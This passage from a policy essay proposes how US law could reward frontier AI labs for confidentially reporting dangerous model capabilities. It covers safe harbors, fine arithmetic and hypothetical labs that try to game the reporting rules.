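Reports should go through a confidential channel to a coordinator outside the enforcement agencies, like the one O'Brien and colleagues propose. A lab that warned the public directly would get the same legal protection but no more, because in Ding's model labs stop using a confidential channel if they gain much less from it than from a public warning.

Kolt and colleagues usefully suggest that a lab could report a dangerous capability to some agencies and not others, and that only developers that contribute information would receive any. The second idea gives labs a reason to join, but it also lets rivals see their reports. Sharing with other labs should probably wait until defenders have acted. The labs already have their own agreement to share information about capabilities of concern, but it is hard to learn from because, according to Future of Life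 Institute (2025), details of how they use it are unclear.

Permanent secrecy would let a lab and its regulator ignore a hazard together. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that if assessors' findings stay private, more developers may agree to take part, but they face no public pressure to fix serious problems. Publishing only that a review took place could be worse, because readers might infer that the lab's practices were adequate.

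The coordinator should therefore publish a summary once the lab has fixed the problem, and in any case within 120 days. It would describe the hazard, the lab's response and any disagreement about whether that response was enough. The lab would have a week to correct factual errors and request redactions, but the coordinator would control the final text. A 2005 version of CPSC's rules also ended secrecy at a set point. Companies could ask the agency to conceal even the fact that they had reported, but it stopped honoring those requests once staff had made a preliminary hazard determination. Competitors would still learn something from a summary, and they might guess which lab it described.

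### A letter, a safe harbor or a fixed discount?

Congress could deliver these protections in different legal forms, and the choice matters more when the facts change every week.

| Form | If the facts change next week | What officials must judge | Easiest way to abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter for one lab | It may be out of date | Whether this model's safeguards are adequate | Leaving out awkward facts |
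| Safe harbor for every lab | It still protects the report, and the lab files an update | Whether the report met the conditions | Filing vague or trivial reports |
| Fixed penalty discount | It still applies | Whether the lab committed a fault and reported it in time | Treating the lower fine as a business expense |

The safe harbor fits a changing hazard best, because it protects the act of reporting whatever later tests find. It also gives every lab the same terms, so officials can't favor one company. A fixed discount works for procedural faults but offers nothing to a lab that hasn't broken a rule. Only a letter can answer Dunmore's question about its filters. The scheme should therefore use a safe harbor for reports, a discount for late paperwork and short-lived letters for safeguards.

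Only the letters require much technical expertise. A lawyer can check whether a report arrived within 72 hours, but judging a filter takes people who know how to attack it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, has some of those people but can't punish a lab, while state attorneys general can sue labs but have few testers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a lab could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the agency's staffing. The institute also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, and that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

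That small number makes the job seem feasible. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos within weeks of its announcement. An agency with similar staff could probably tell Dunmore whether its filters keep attacks below the trigger, but it could not honestly promise that the model is safe, and a letter shouldn't imply that it is.

### Dunmore's six weeks

Here is how the scheme might work if everyone did their job.

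| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nine of 20 testers break into the simulated hospital network with the model's help |
| 2 | Dunmore sends the coordinator a one-page notice with the raw scores, restricts access to the model and preserves its logs |
| 4 | The coordinator alerts CISA and appoints an outside evaluator |
| 12 | The evaluator tests the model with Dunmore's planned filters, and 6 of 20 people still succeed |
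| 14 | Dunmore files its full report and a plan for better filters |
| 16 | Officials reply that the planned filters are inadequate and explain what would be enough |
| 18 | CISA tells the main hospital software suppliers how the attacks worked, without naming Dunmore |
| 33 | The evaluator tests the new filters, and 3 of 60 people succeed |
| 35 | Officials write that they don't object to this version with these filters |
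| 42 | Dunmore releases the model on schedule |
| 120 | The coordinator publishes a summary |

The second retest needs 60 people because a sample of 20 would leave too much uncertainty. If 1 person in 20 succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 25%, which is above the trigger. If 3 in 60 succeeded, the observed rate would be the same, but the plausible maximum would fall to about 14%.

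Suppose the new filters cost $5 million. In the earlier example, concealing the hazard would cost Dunmore $20 million on average, so reporting is cheaper if its other costs stay below $15 million. If each week's delay costs $10 million, officials can delay the release by only a week and a half before concealment becomes cheaper. They should therefore have 14 days from the first notice to answer. If they miss that deadline, Dunmore could release the model at its own risk, without a letter.

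An attacker might still get past the new filters in March and shut down a hospital. The hospital could sue, and its lawyers could obtain the logs from day 0. They would also find the later tests, which Dunmore could cite as evidence that it had been careful, though a court might not agree.

### Three labs that try to game the scheme

Ashby, another invented lab, sees the same result as Dunmore on the same day but reports it on day 41. It hopes to argue later that officials knew about the hazard and didn't object. The logs record when its testers saw the result, so Ashby pays the full fine for reporting late. The statute should also specify that silence from officials isn't approval, and the 14-day period for their answer starts only when Ashby reports. If Ashby releases the model the day after reporting, it also loses any discount on its other procedural fines. To claim that it discovered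 the hazard on day 41, Ashby would have to run the test that late, which would break the 30-day rule.

Suppose Corwen files 400 findings in a month and puts the serious one at number 312. If each takes two hours to read, five full-time reviewers need four weeks to read them all, and the deadline for an answer passes. American banks show how easily this could happen. They must report suspicious transactions, and federal law protects them from lawsuits over those reports. In fiscal year 2023, they and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports. Frontier Model Forum (2026), the labs' industry body, warns that confusing incident reporting with general information sharing can produce systems too broad to act on.

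To stop Corwen, the statute could require labs to rank their findings and describe the worst on one page. Officials would have to answer only the top five within 14 days, and a lab that knowingly ranked a serious finding too low would be treated as having concealed it. Some honest labs will rank findings badly, so a mistake shouldn't count as concealment. Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers pay a bond and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith, so Corwen could lose part of its bond.

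Tarn hides its finding until a journalist calls about a leaked memo, then reports it that afternoon. It gets no discount, because officials were about to learn of the hazard anyway. But if Tarn's testers had seen the result only the day before, Tarn would keep its protection, because an honest lab should get its full 72 hours even if a journalist calls first.

Officials may still want to reward Tarn for technical details missing from the memo. But a discount of up to 75%, like the Justice Department's for some late disclosures, would encourage labs to put off reporting until a journalist had the story. A smaller discount, perhaps 20%, would reward the details without encouraging delay.

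### Where the scheme still fails

Staff can try out a dangerous capability without registering a test or writing anything down. The scheme will miss these informal tests unless an employee tells officials.

Some hazards also cannot be repaired. Software companies can patch a hospital's systems, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months or longer. Officials could ask the lab to restrict access to a model that helps design such a pathogen, but that would not cover similar models that other labs build later. If the lab has already published the model's weights, it is too late to restrict access.

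The European Commission could also demand the same facts and use them in its own case, whatever an American statute promised.

The coordinator might also fail to act. An FAA supervisor once knowingly let Southwest fly uninspected planes, and a coordinator could become just as comfortable with five familiar labs. The 120-day summary would eventually expose this, but possibly after an attack.

### Would a mandate make rewards unnecessary?

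The strongest objection is that the government shouldn't reward labs for obeying the law, just as drivers get no discount for reporting an accident. It could instead require labs to test and report, fine those that don't, and protect employees who expose violations. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026), a little-known working paper, argues that voluntary disclosure of incidents is structurally inadequate and that governments should make it mandatory. Rewards also have drawbacks, since use protection denies the hospital's lawyers one document and large rewards can speed up a race.

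Much of this is right, and the scheme is mostly a mandate. But penalties alone are harder to set than they look. In the earlier example, failing to run a required test carries an $11 million fine. Suppose that reporting a hazard would cost Dunmore $22 million, with $10 million from delay and $12 million from added legal risk. The table shows Dunmore's expected costs, in millions of dollars, before it runs the test.

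| Rules | Skip the test | Test and conceal | Test and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million fine for concealment | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| $120 million fine for concealment | 6.7 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| $100 million fine, and use protection halves the legal risk | 6.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| $120 million fine, and the fine for skipping rises to $12 million | 7.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |

Under the original fine, Dunmore tests and conceals the result. Raising the fine for concealment makes it skip the test instead, so officials lose even the logs. With use protection, it tests and reports without higher fines. The last row shows that a mandate can do the same on its own if officials catch enough skipped tests and can recognize weak tests. If they can't do both, protecting the report leaves more room for error.

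Chemical companies had been required to report hazardous findings, under threat of penalties, for 14 years when the EPA announced its fixed-price program in 1991. They then handed over more than 10,000 studies. Some companies had probably been unsure whether old studies counted, and presumably sent in doubtful ones to be safe. The mandate helped the offer succeed, because companies paid the fixed price out of fear of a much larger fine later. But the mandate alone had left many studies in company files.

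Companies didn't disclose everything under the program. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of failing to report its 1981 finding that a chemical used to make Teflon could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont settled the following year for $16.5 million. A lab with a comparable secret might also fail to report it, even if the price of reporting were fixed, and officials would need information from employees and independent evidence to find it.

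Regulators and reformers often combine reporting duties with incentives. The CPSC added Fast Track to a legal duty to report, and the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's proposal includes a safe harbor for prompt self-disclosure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of the most serious events and leave near misses voluntary. Reporting Dunmore's finding would not be mandatory under that approach, because no such event has happened yet.

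If Congress adopted both the duty and the protection, officials could later check whether the protection was worth keeping. They could compare labs' confidential test logs with their reports, as Ding suggests, and ask employees about tests that labs had abandoned. If labs reported nearly everything and still tested widely, Congress could let the discount on fines expire for future reports and see whether labs kept reporting.
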